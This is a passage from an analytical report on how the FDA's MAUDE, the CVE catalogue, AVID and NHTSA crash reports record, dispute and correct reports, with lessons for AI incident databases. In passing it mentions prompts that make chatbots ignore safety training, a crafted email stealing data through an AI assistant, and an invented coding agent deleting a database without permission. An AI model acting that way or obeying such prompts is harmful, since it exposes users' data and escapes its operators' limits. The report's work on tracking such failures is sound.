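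Reporting errors can also make the database undercount events. For decades the FDA let some companies send spreadsheets that summarised many events instead of reporting each one. It announced an end to that programme in 2019, but Kenner (2026) reports in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* that the agency kept allowing summary reports through exemptions it never made public. The *BMJ* study Kenner covered found that 57% of the summary reports described an adverse event without identifying any problem with the device or its use. Another 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, so the database missed nearly 12,000 events.

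The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate event rates, track them over time or compare devices, because many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and nobody knows how often each device is used. Often, nobody has verified that the device caused the event.

MAUDE adds corrections to a report without erasing the earlier text. A follow-up report keeps the original report number, and its text goes below what was already there. Readers can also see how many follow-ups there have been and when the FDA received each one. One set of monthly files from 2026 contained 261,298 new records and 614,484 changes to existing ones, so a researcher who downloads MAUDE once and never updates the copy will soon have many outdated records.

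### AI-enabled devices in MAUDE

The FDA has authorised hundreds of medical devices that contain AI, so MAUDE is an early test of how well an established reporting system handles AI failures. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in a dataset of 823 AI-enabled devices. About 91% of the reports described malfunctions, 9% injuries and 0.2% deaths.

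Most of the reports concerned very few products. A system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 and a blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but this doesn't match their table, in which the four largest device categories contain 776 reports, or 82%. By either figure, MAUDE contains almost nothing about most AI devices.

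The reports also lack much of what an investigator would need. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, which matters particularly for AI because a model trained on one group of patients may perform badly on another. The date was missing from 32%. By the paper's own counts, 610 reports (65%, although the text gives 73%) didn't show whether the reporter was a health professional. Reports about other devices also had gaps, but fewer.

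Even the most serious labels could be wrong. The sample contained two reports labelled as deaths, both about the glucose monitor. In each, a relative had told the company that a user had died but had not blamed the device. One relative later made clear that the death was unrelated, and the other described a patient with many health problems. In another report, a company recorded an injury after its heart analysis missed a patient's disease, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake. The follow-up text contained the right explanation in such cases, but a count of the labels would still show two deaths linked to AI.

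The number of reports was an equally poor guide to danger. Many of the glucose monitor's reports described user mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A platform for monitoring hospital patients had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, tested these reports against an outside measure, namely whether the device was later subject to a recall. They followed 903 AI-enabled devices and searched both MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries:

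| Where they found a report or notice | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 | 17% |
| Neither | 826 | 22 | 3% |

Devices in both sources were far more likely to be recalled than devices in neither, so the reports were informative. But 22 of the 43 recalls involved devices with no matching report or notice. The search relied on the names of devices and manufacturers, so it may have missed some matches. Even so, the absence of a report in MAUDE is weak evidence that an AI device is safe.

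Incomplete reports turned out to be worth keeping, because they included warnings about some of the devices that most needed attention. Of the 18 devices with a report or notice coded for insufficient information, nine were recalled, compared with 34 of the other 885. Widely used devices may simply attract more incomplete reports and more recalls, and the link was much less certain after allowing for other factors.

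A more basic problem is that some AI failures don't appear in any single case. Babic and colleagues describe a device that gives every one of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No individual patient could report a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease might still be healthy. Only someone with all 100 results can see the error. The same is true of a model that works worse for one ethnic group, or one whose accuracy declines as the patients change. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on how their devices perform and on changes to training data or conditions of use. These updates would catch some failures that individual reports can't, but they would depend on companies measuring their own products honestly.

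### What changed in 2026

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which it expects to save about $120 million over five years. Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *A Medical Device Manufacturer’s First Introduction* that AEMS is largely FAERS under another name. It took over the drug reports and now also displays vaccine reports, although VAERS still exists as a joint FDA and CDC system.

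The FDA planned to replace MAUDE by the end of May. In *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), Morgan Lewis expected the new system to offer device reports going back to 1986, while MAUDE covers only ten years. The change took longer than planned. MAUDE's search page was still online in late July, and on 18 August a news service published *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026).

AEMS publishes reports almost as soon as they arrive, while FAERS was updated every three months. Researchers can spot a signal earlier, but they will also see more initial reports that nobody has followed up. The Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* warns that search results for vaccines omit much of the narrative and the outcomes, which could mislead people. The CDC's search tool is harder to use but contains more of this detail. An AI database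 that published submissions instantly would face the same trade-off between speed and follow-up, and would need to label unchecked ones prominently.

A second change affects who reports. On 8 October 2026 the US health department (HHS, 2026) announced a set of actions on vaccine injuries. Alvarado (2026) writes in *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* that they include paying doctors who report suspected side effects. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary behind the plan, founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office (Aboulenein, 2026, *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*).

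Doctors report too little, partly because the form takes time they don't have during a clinic, so paying them could bring in reports that are now missing. Scott accepts that VAERS should be easier to use, but objects that the payment rewards doctors for attributing an illness to a vaccine, while nobody checks whether they are right. The number of recorded injuries would then rise whether or not vaccines were causing more harm. Labeling each report to show whether the doctor was paid would avoid much of this problem, because analysts could separate out the paid reports and compare similar reports from before and after the change.

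## The CVE vulnerability catalogue: disputed and rejected records

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue lists software flaws, most of which attackers have never used. A CVE record therefore describes a hazard rather than an incident. Each flaw gets an identifier made up of a year and a number, such as CVE-2020-19909, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. The catalogue is useful to compare with AI incident databases because it has a label for disputed records and a fixed process for withdrawing incorrect ones.

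### Who may assign an identifier, and on what evidence

Many organisations share the work of examining flaws. Tod Beardsley, a CVE Board member, writes in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) that the programme has recruited nearly 500 organisations as CVE Numbering Authorities, which can assign identifiers. Many are software companies or open-source projects that cover their own products. Others are research groups, national response teams and firms that run bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws). MITRE, a US nonprofit, is the programme's secretariat and assigns identifiers as a last resort.

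The current rules took effect on 25 August 2026. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), an authority should assign an identifier if:

- it has "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists;
- somebody has disclosed the vulnerability publicly, or will;
- the product falls within the authority's agreed scope.

The CVE rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that "can be exploited" with a negative effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. A weakness qualifies even if nobody has exploited it yet, which gives users a chance to install a fix before the first attack.

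The AI Incident Database's editors normally exclude a working exploit that harmed no outsider, but a CVE numbering authority would regard the same exploit as excellent evidence of a vulnerability. The CVE rules do exclude flaws that were deliberately built into software for teaching or research.

The rules let each authority decide what counts as "reasonable evidence". If an authority still can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign the identifier so that people can refer to the problem. MITRE asks a requester to identify the affected product, categorise the flaw and state a good-faith belief that the flaw is valid. Before publishing, its staff assess the evidence "to the extent practical", a standard that permits very light checks.

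The organisation with the most appropriate scope, usually the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign a CVE identifier. This gives the decision to the people who know the code best, who also have the most reason to deny a problem. If the flaw is already public and the maker refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation has to decide instead. If the flaw is still secret and the maker denies that it exists, the person who found it has to open a formal dispute.

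The CVE programme gives each version of its rules a number and a date, and lists the main changes. It also doesn't apply new rules to old records. A researcher who finds a jump in the data can therefore check whether a rule changed that month, which is much harder with the OECD monitor.

### Reserved, published, rejected and disputed

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) page *Vulnerability Status* describes three states for a CVE record. "Disputed" is a tag, rather than a state, that an authority adds to a published record.

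| Label | Meaning | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | An authority or researcher has set the number aside | The number, without details |
| Published | An authority has released the record | A description, an affected product and at least one public reference |
| Disputed (tag) | Somebody contests the record | The whole record, with an explanation of the dispute |
| Rejected | The record is no longer valid | The number and normally the reason |

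A reserved CVE number may never lead to a published record, just as the Agent Incident Registry may never find a source for some of its quarantined leads.

An authority may reject a published record if it finds that no vulnerability exists, that it used the wrong number or that two records describe the same flaw. It must explain why. The number stays in the catalogue so that people can see it is invalid, and nobody may use it for another flaw. Rejected numbers remain in security notices and patch notes for years, so reusing one would make those documents appear to describe a different flaw.

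According to NVD's *CVE FAQs*, the description of a rejected record explains the rejection, so the original description no longer appears there. A nullified drug report, by contrast, keeps the sender's first account for auditors. Beardsley had to search the change history of the catalogue's public files to find out which rejected records had once been published. An AI database could easily keep both the explanation and the original description.

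The disputed tag marks disagreements that nobody has settled. Chris Coffin of the CVE team explained that in these cases "CVE is making no determination as to which party is correct" (Coffin, 2017). The rules now require the authority to give an explanation and programme members to show it with the tag wherever they display the record. Software can read the tag, so a researcher can count disputed records separately or leave them out. This is much harder to do with the word "allegedly" in the AI Incident Database.

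Beardsley counted how often authorities use these labels, grouping records by the year in their identifiers:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 31,103 | 38,912 | 40,480 |
| Rejected before publication | 517 | 547 | 1,545 |
| Rejected after publication, with no dispute | 69 | 108 | 85 |
| Rejected after a dispute | 17 | 82 | 18 |
| Still disputed in January 2026 | 126 | 105 | 120 |

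Beardsley counts 85 2025 records as rejected after publication. The 18 rejected after a dispute seem to be additional, because the three kinds of rejection add up to the total of 1,648. Together that makes 103 records rejected after publication, or about one record in 400. Most disputed records survived in 2023 and 2025. In 2024 there were 187 records that were either still disputed or rejected after a dispute, and authorities had rejected 82 of them.

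The one-in-400 figure does not measure the catalogue's error rate. Beardsley suggests that most records may be sound, but also that disputing one may be so tiresome that few people bother. Some authorities don't try to exclude every harmless bug. According to jericho.blog's *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean* (2026), the team behind the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, assigns identifiers on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug", knowing that some are not. The team published the third-highest number of CVE records in 2025.

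A dispute can also last forever. The CVE Board has acknowledged in its minutes that permanently disputed records remain a challenge for its policy. The "disputed" tag accurately describes an unresolved argument, but it gives the parties no reason to resolve it.

### CVE-2020-19909: a bug that needed a 25-day wait

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. One of its options sets how many seconds it should wait before retrying a failed transfer. Version 7.65.2 converted this number to milliseconds by multiplying it by 1,000. If the result was too large for the space reserved for it, the number overflowed, and curl could wait for a much shorter time than the user had asked for.

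On systems that store the number in 32 bits, the largest possible value is 2,147,483,647 milliseconds:

2,147,483,647 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 24.9 days

The bug therefore occurred only if someone told curl to wait more than three weeks, or more than 292 million years on 64-bit systems.

curl's security team had dealt with the problem long before it got a CVE record. According to curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023), the team decided on 27 July 2019 that it was a "plain bug", fixed it two days later and released the fix that September. An unknown person then obtained an identifier through MITRE, which reserved the number in August 2020 and published the record on 22 August 2023. The description was a single sentence about an integer overflow. curl's developers learned of it three days later, when somebody mentioned it on their mailing list.

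By then the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had rated the bug 9.8 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2020-19909* page preserves both that assessment and the one that replaced it:

| | 24 August 2023 | 5 September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker has to be | Anywhere on the network | On the machine |
| Access needed beforehand | None | Low |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | None |
| Loss of integrity | High | None |
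| Loss of availability | High | Low |
| Score | 9.8 | 3.3 |

The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, version 3.1. For a flaw like this one, its formula adds a number for how easily somebody could exploit the flaw to a number for the possible damage, then rounds up to one decimal place:

- First score: 3.887 + 5.873 = 9.760, rounded up to 9.8
- Revised score: 1.835 + 1.412 = 3.247, rounded up to 3.3

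The formula worked correctly both times, but the first score was wrong because the NVD's analysts had almost no information. They told Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, that their policy in such cases is to assume the worst, which Stenberg's follow-up post calls "Panic by default". The policy protects people from serious flaws that are poorly described. But a lack of detail is also a reason to doubt that a flaw is serious, and here the policy led to nearly the highest possible score.

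Stenberg had published his objections on 26 August in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023), and asked MITRE to reject the record. He argued that nobody would set such a delay except to trigger the bug. He also argued that immediate retries by curl would not be an attack, since a web browser makes several transfers at once whenever somebody opens a page.

MITRE refused, replying that the overflow was a valid weakness that could lead to denial of service, meaning that repeated requests might overwhelm another system. It kept the record and marked it as disputed. The first dispute note attributed the objection to "some third parties". A later version changed this to "many parties" and added that the danger was "not especially plausible".

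Stenberg had the better argument about the bug, and MITRE's note came close to his view. MITRE's decision still had some value, because anyone who looks up the number can find the objection and a link to his post. If MITRE had rejected the record, the number would also have stayed in the catalogue, with a clearer warning that people could ignore it. Stenberg would have a stronger case under the current rules, which advise authorities not to treat behaviour without a security impact as a vulnerability.

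The CVE Program's entry *CVE-2020-19909* (2023) was still published and still disputed in October 2026. On 14 October, seven years after curl fixed the bug, Siemens added several industrial controllers to the list of affected products. The addition shows that a doubtful record can still create work years later for people who had no part in the dispute, though it doesn't show that anyone could harm those controllers.

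### What happened when curl could decide for itself

curl later became a numbering authority, largely to prevent more records like this one. By mid-2026 it had published 57 vulnerabilities in that role, and somebody had disputed its judgement for the first time. The new dispute was the reverse of the old one, because the reporter wanted an identifier and curl refused to assign it.

Stenberg describes the case in *a CVE dispute*. When curl connects to a website, it checks that the site's security certificate matches the name in the address. A bug made it accept a certificate for *.example.com when the address began with a dot, as in .example.com. Ordinary internet addresses can't start with a dot, so an attack would have required several other unlikely conditions. The curl project fixed the bug in December 2025 but considered the risk too small for a CVE record.

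The dispute reached curl on 10 February 2026. MITRE asked the developers for their reasons in February, May and June, and they gave much the same answer each time. MITRE decided in curl's favour on 24 June.

Stenberg's main argument is that an unnecessary record creates work for other people. He estimates that people have installed curl's library about 30 billion times, so each new record makes security teams around the world check and update their systems. The curl project does almost none of this work. An AI database that publishes a weak allegation also creates work for others.

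A developer protecting its reputation could use the same argument to hide a real flaw. curl published its discussion with the reporter, so outsiders could judge its reasons, and MITRE could have overruled curl. If an AI company decided first whether its own model's failure deserved a record, it would need both checks. Even with both checks, four and a half months is a long time to wait for an answer about one bug.

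### Existence, severity and real-world use

The original severity score of 9.8 came from the NVD, not the CVE catalogue, although people often confuse the two. The US standards agency NIST runs the NVD, which copies every published CVE record and adds analysis such as severity scores and lists of affected products. NVD staff can change a score but can't reject a CVE record.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a third list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, of flaws that attackers have used. Severity does not determine inclusion, so CISA may add a moderate flaw within days and never add a more severe one.

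| Source | What a reader can learn | CVE-2020-19909 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE catalogue | Whether somebody has identified a flaw, and whether others contest it | Published and disputed |
| NVD | How serious the flaw could be | 9.8, later 3.3 |
| CISA | Whether anyone has exploited it | No exploitation, in an assessment from July 2024 |

Because each judgement has its own source, staff can correct one without reopening the others. The NVD cut the severity score on the curl record in 12 days, even though MITRE wouldn't reject the record. In an AI incident database, a single entry usually has to cover the weakness, the possible harm and what happened to a particular victim.

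The example of the invented logistics firm shows why that is awkward. Suppose its coding agent could delete a database without the required permission, but a clean-up script caused the reported deletion. An editor should withdraw the incident record but keep a separate record of the weakness. If both were in a single record, withdrawing it would also remove the report of a real hazard, and keeping it would leave a false incident on file.

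CISA also uses the three judgements to decide what US federal agencies must fix first. Under its directive of 10 June 2026, agencies consider whether the affected system can be reached from the internet, whether the flaw is on the exploited list, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. In the worst case, they have three days to fix the flaw and must check whether somebody has already broken in (Cornelißen 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

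### More than 100,000 records in 2026

By mid-November 2026 numbering authorities had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities since January, over twice the total for 2025. The count comes from VulnCheck, a security company, and Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, an article for the French technology site Clubic, adds that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of them with the help of AI. Cornelißen gives VulnCheck's exact figure for 13 November as 100,222, of which attackers had exploited about 1.4%:

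1,363 ÷ 100,222 = 1.36%

The share has stayed roughly the same, but a steady share of a doubled total means about twice as many exploited flaws.

The 1.4% is also likely to rise for this year's flaws. In the first half of 2026, the median time between publication and exploitation was 80 days, so attackers had hardly had time to use many of the flaws published in October. The figure also depends on who counts the exploited flaws. Google's researchers found 141 in the first eight months of the year (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues, showed 674 new listings for the same number of months. Its operators refuse to divide listings by CVE records, because the number of records has grown partly as more organisations have gained the right to issue them.

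APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) links the growth to AI, but also to authorities clearing old backlogs and to researchers examining open-source projects that few people had looked at before.

The NVD couldn't keep up. NIST (2026) announced that submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and the backlog still grew. On 15 April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse everything and gave priority to three groups:

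- flaws on CISA's exploited list, which it aims to process within one business day, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Changing CVE Enrichment for Vulnerability Database* (2026);
- flaws in software that the federal government uses;
- flaws in software that an executive order defines as critical.

The NVD still lists all other records but doesn't schedule them for analysis unless somebody asks. It also moved its backlog from before March 2026 into this group. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one, so an authority's inflated score is less likely to get a second assessment.

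NIST was right to limit which vulnerabilities it analyses rather than which ones it admits. A flaw without a severity score still has a CVE number, so somebody can study it later, whereas a rejected submission might disappear. AI databases could do the same during a surge by publishing a short record marked "not yet reviewed". The risk is that reviewers choose familiar problems first and leave new kinds of failure until last.

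### Machine-written reports, false and true

curl has also faced a flood of poor reports. In early 2026 it ended its bug bounty, and JFrog's *Vulnerability or not a Vulnerability* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, attributes the decision to AI-written reports that looked plausible at first. A person can produce such a report in minutes, but a developer may need hours to show that the flaw isn't there. Ending the payments removed a reason to send in guesses without demanding more proof from honest reporters, though it also took money from people who found real flaws.

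curl made a second change on 26 October. According to Cornelißen, it now accepts reports of low and medium severity only as public posts, and keeps the private channel for high and critical ones. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had fallen below "high". More people can now help to check and fix the minor ones, but attackers can read them too. The arrangement would fail if a reporter underestimated a serious flaw and posted it publicly.

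Even a demonstration is no longer reliable evidence of a flaw on its own. VulnCheck's staff had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake AI-written exploits have become common for prominent flaws, and that supposed exploits containing no exploit code were even more common. An editor who accepted a link to a demonstration without running it could admit a record of a flaw that nobody had shown to exist.

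However, AI also finds a great many genuine flaws. Anthropic (2026) published these figures for vulnerabilities its models had found by 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they examined, a far better record than that of the reports that led curl to end its bounty. But they examined only about one in six, and the share would be lower among the rest if Anthropic sent them the most promising ones first. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers, warning that some might be false. According to APNIC, AI-assisted searches have helped developers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, find and fix hundreds of problems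 in a single release cycle.

A ban on machine-written reports would therefore exclude thousands of real vulnerabilities. Reproducing the flaw is a much better test of a report than checking whether a person wrote it. But reproduction takes time, and maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the findings Anthropic had reported to them.

### AVID and failures that happen only sometimes

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) applies the CVE model to AI and uses similar identifiers, such as AVID-2022-V001. Volunteers founded it under a nonprofit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. AVID separates a "vulnerability", a general way for a model to fail, from a "report", one example with evidence. Several reports can support the same vulnerability. An AVID report is often closer to a test result than to the news articles that the AI Incident Database collects.

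AVID covers security, ethics and performance, so it can include a language model that completes sentences with gender stereotypes. The CVE catalogue would normally exclude that case because it has no security impact. But CVE rules forbid an authority from refusing an identifier solely because of the type of technology, so a flaw that lets a crafted email steal data through an AI assistant can qualify like any other.

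The model fits less well when a failure is a matter of chance. curl's overflow happened every time somebody entered a large enough number on an affected system. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model reveals private data in 2% of attempts, and a reviewer tries the prompt 20 times. The chance of seeing no failure is:

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

A careful reviewer would conclude two times out of three that the report was false. The reviewer would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Rejecting a report because somebody couldn't reproduce it in a few attempts would therefore remove many true ones, and the disputed tag would be a better choice. The record should give the number of attempts and failures, the exact prompt, the model version, the settings and the date. AVID's format has room for measurements of this kind.

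It is also harder to tell when a flaw in an AI model has been fixed. A CVE record can name the version that fixed a software flaw, but retraining a model might only reduce its failure rate from 2% to 0.2%. Somebody has to decide whether that counts as fixed, and the answer should depend on how much harm one failure does and how many people use the model. A company can also update a model on its own servers without telling anyone. If the failure then disappears, an outsider can't tell whether the original report was wrong or the company fixed the problem.

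It is also hard to decide what counts as a single AI flaw. CVE authorities assign separate numbers to flaws that can be fixed independently. If a thousand differently worded prompts make a chatbot ignore its safety training, they could reveal a thousand flaws or just one. Under the CVE rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique shouldn't usually count as a vulnerability. Applying this rule to chatbots would exclude many of these prompts and keep the catalogue from growing endlessly, but researchers would lose the evidence of how often the safeguards fail. AVID's two levels are a better solution, because one vulnerability can hold all thousand examples.

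## Automated-vehicle crash reports and confidential pilot reports

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and it publishes most of what they send. Pilots who make a mistake can report it voluntarily to NASA, which removes their names before publishing anything. The crash reports are much easier to trace and correct, but people are more likely to admit their own errors in a confidential report.

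### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, like the one in a robotaxi, can do all the driving in at least some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed, but a person has to pay attention throughout. The order took effect on 16 June 2025 and applies to crashes on public roads if the system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

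| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
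| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The deadline runs from the day the company receives "notice" of the crash, which can come from the vehicle's own data, a customer, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must report even if it disputes the claim or has not verified it. Under this rule, the mistaken police account of the 2021 Tesla crash in Texas would probably have been enough to require a report. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

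"Engaged" also has a broad meaning. It includes an attempt to switch the system on that the vehicle rejected, so a report doesn't establish that the automation was driving at the moment of impact or that it caused the crash. The news article *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three deadly crashes that Tesla's reports had added to the federal records. Those reports are a good reason to investigate the crashes, but they don't show what went wrong.

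Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to send an update. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although the agency often took several days to follow up. Companies had also argued that rushing made errors more likely. The amendment ended reports of driver-assistance crashes that had to be reported only because a vehicle was towed. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the amended version dropped some reporting and did little about companies that underreport.

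In March 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on extending the data collection for another three years. It received 14 and decided to keep the order in its current form.

One minor incident shows how hard it is to set a reporting threshold. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) cite report 30270-4274, about a vehicle that scraped its undercarriage while turning left into a parking lot. They don't consider it a true crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, conducted the study. Its article *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a scrape like this as an example of what companies had to report before the amendment. But the amended order still covers damage below $1,000 when no other vehicle was involved, so a company might have to report the same scrape today.

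### How a report changes

As in the FDA's drug database, each report keeps one permanent number, the Report ID, and every update gets a new version number. Take an invented crash in which a car runs into the back of a driverless taxi:

1. The taxi transmits data showing that an airbag deployed. The company files version 1 within five days, names the vehicle's data as its source and enters the severity of any injury as unknown.
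2. Three weeks later a lawyer writes that a passenger went to hospital. The company files version 2 by the 15th of the next month, adding the claim as a source and raising the severity.
3. The hospital's records then show that the passenger had a bruise and needed no treatment. In version 3 the company lowers the severity and explains why.

Each version of a report must be complete in itself, and the public file keeps the older versions, so a researcher can use the latest one alone or compare it with earlier ones to see what changed.

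One weakness is that the injury field mixes claims with findings. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) explains that the field gives the highest severity that anyone has "confirmed or alleged". In version 2, the passenger's injury would therefore look the same whether the hospital had confirmed it or only the lawyer had mentioned it. The source field helps a little, but it applies to the whole report and doesn't show which source supports which fact.

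The duty to update is also limited to crashes on the five-day track and to nine fields, including injury severity, source, narrative and whether the automation was engaged. The company has to pass on new information it receives, but it doesn't have to look for any. NHTSA expects updates to 9% of its driver-assistance reports and 4% of its five-day reports on automated driving systems. A report may have only one version because the first account was right or because nobody looked any further.

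A company that finds an error should tell NHTSA, mention the correction in an updated report and, if appropriate, ask the agency to replace the faulty one. The order has no separate procedure for withdrawing a report. If logs show that the automation was off, the company can change the engagement field, and researchers who use the latest version can then exclude the crash.

### Several reports of one crash

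The carmaker, the software developer and the fleet operator used to file separate reports of the same crash. NHTSA found that the duplicates added little and sometimes caused confusion. Since June 2025, one company's report has been enough, unless another company has materially different information.

NHTSA links reports of the same crash with a Same Incident ID, but warns that the ID can be missing or wrong, for example when a company has entered the vehicle's identification number incorrectly. Teoh and colleagues write that the ID links reports only within one company, and recommend changing it. However, Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that it already linked 149 groups of reports filed by both Cruise, a robotaxi company, and its owner General Motors, and another 139 filed by both Waymo and its contractor Transdev. Jang had to merge only five more pairs to reach a total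 of 2,668 incidents. This is fairly strong evidence that the ID now links reports across companies, though Jang confirmed those five pairs from report numbers in the narratives and may have missed duplicates that lacked them.

### What the public file leaves out

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA withholds the information until its chief counsel decides whether the request is justified. The order tells companies to keep these requests narrow, but Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the narratives they read had some text removed, and that companies had withheld a few completely.

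These three fields are especially useful for preventing another crash. An engineer at a rival company would want to know what the vehicle did, whether it was outside its intended conditions and whether a later software version behaves differently. Confidential filings under state AI laws create a similar problem.

NHTSA's download page for the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, also warns about comparing companies. Some vehicles send crash data to their makers almost immediately, while other makers may learn of a crash only from a customer's complaint weeks later. A company that monitors its vehicles well can therefore appear more dangerous than one that misses most of its crashes. Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that without these figures, the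 data are suitable for spotting problems but not for comparing risks.

### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

Waymo publishes the mileage of its driverless cars voluntarily, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate for them. They began with every record of Level 4 vehicles, which can drive without human supervision in certain conditions, from July 2021 to December 2024. Most of the work was cleaning the data:

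| What remained | Number |
|---|---|
| Records in the public files | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing repeated reports | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation in use and a usable narrative | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police | 159 |
| Crashes among those that involved a Waymo vehicle | 89 |
| Waymo crashes with no human driver in the vehicle | 64 |

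Somebody who had counted the original records as crashes would have overstated the number of incidents by 73%.

The police test was necessary because the comparison crashes came from police databases, and people don't report every minor crash to the police. The three researchers read each narrative and judged how serious the crash was, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. At least two had to agree, and they discussed the cases where no two did.

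Waymo's cars had travelled about 50 million miles without a driver:

64 ÷ 50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles

Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75% lower.

That interval doesn't account for the risk that the researchers misjudged the narratives, but a rough calculation suggests that the result is robust. They classed 308 of Waymo's driverless crashes as too minor to report. Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have to have misclassified about 139 of the 308. Across all companies, the data record some police involvement in 16% of the crashes the researchers classed as too minor. If the same share of Waymo's 308 belonged in the count, its rate would rise to about 2.3, still 44% below the human rate.

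Waymo's injury crashes were 81% less frequent per mile, but this finding needs more caution because 31 of the 64 cars were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The study also can't show how safe other companies' vehicles are, because those companies publish little or no mileage data.

Jang avoided the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human-driven ones. Like the proportional reporting ratio for drugs, this comparison does not give a crash rate, but it allowed Jang to include every company.

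Jang also found that companies' narratives often omit facts that the same companies enter elsewhere on the form. In 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the narrative didn't mention the airbag, so a language model classed the crash as too minor to report. The model's output also tended to match the company's version of events. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model classified only seven that way from the narrative. AI incident databases that use language models to summarise company statements could easily have the same problem.

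A tow is a precise trigger that makes a crash reportable within five days, but it doesn't show that the crash was severe. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, against 159 in which the other vehicle did. Automated vehicles were usually the ones hit, often while stationary, so damage alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Operators also tow vehicles that can no longer drive themselves, even after a slight bump.

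### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

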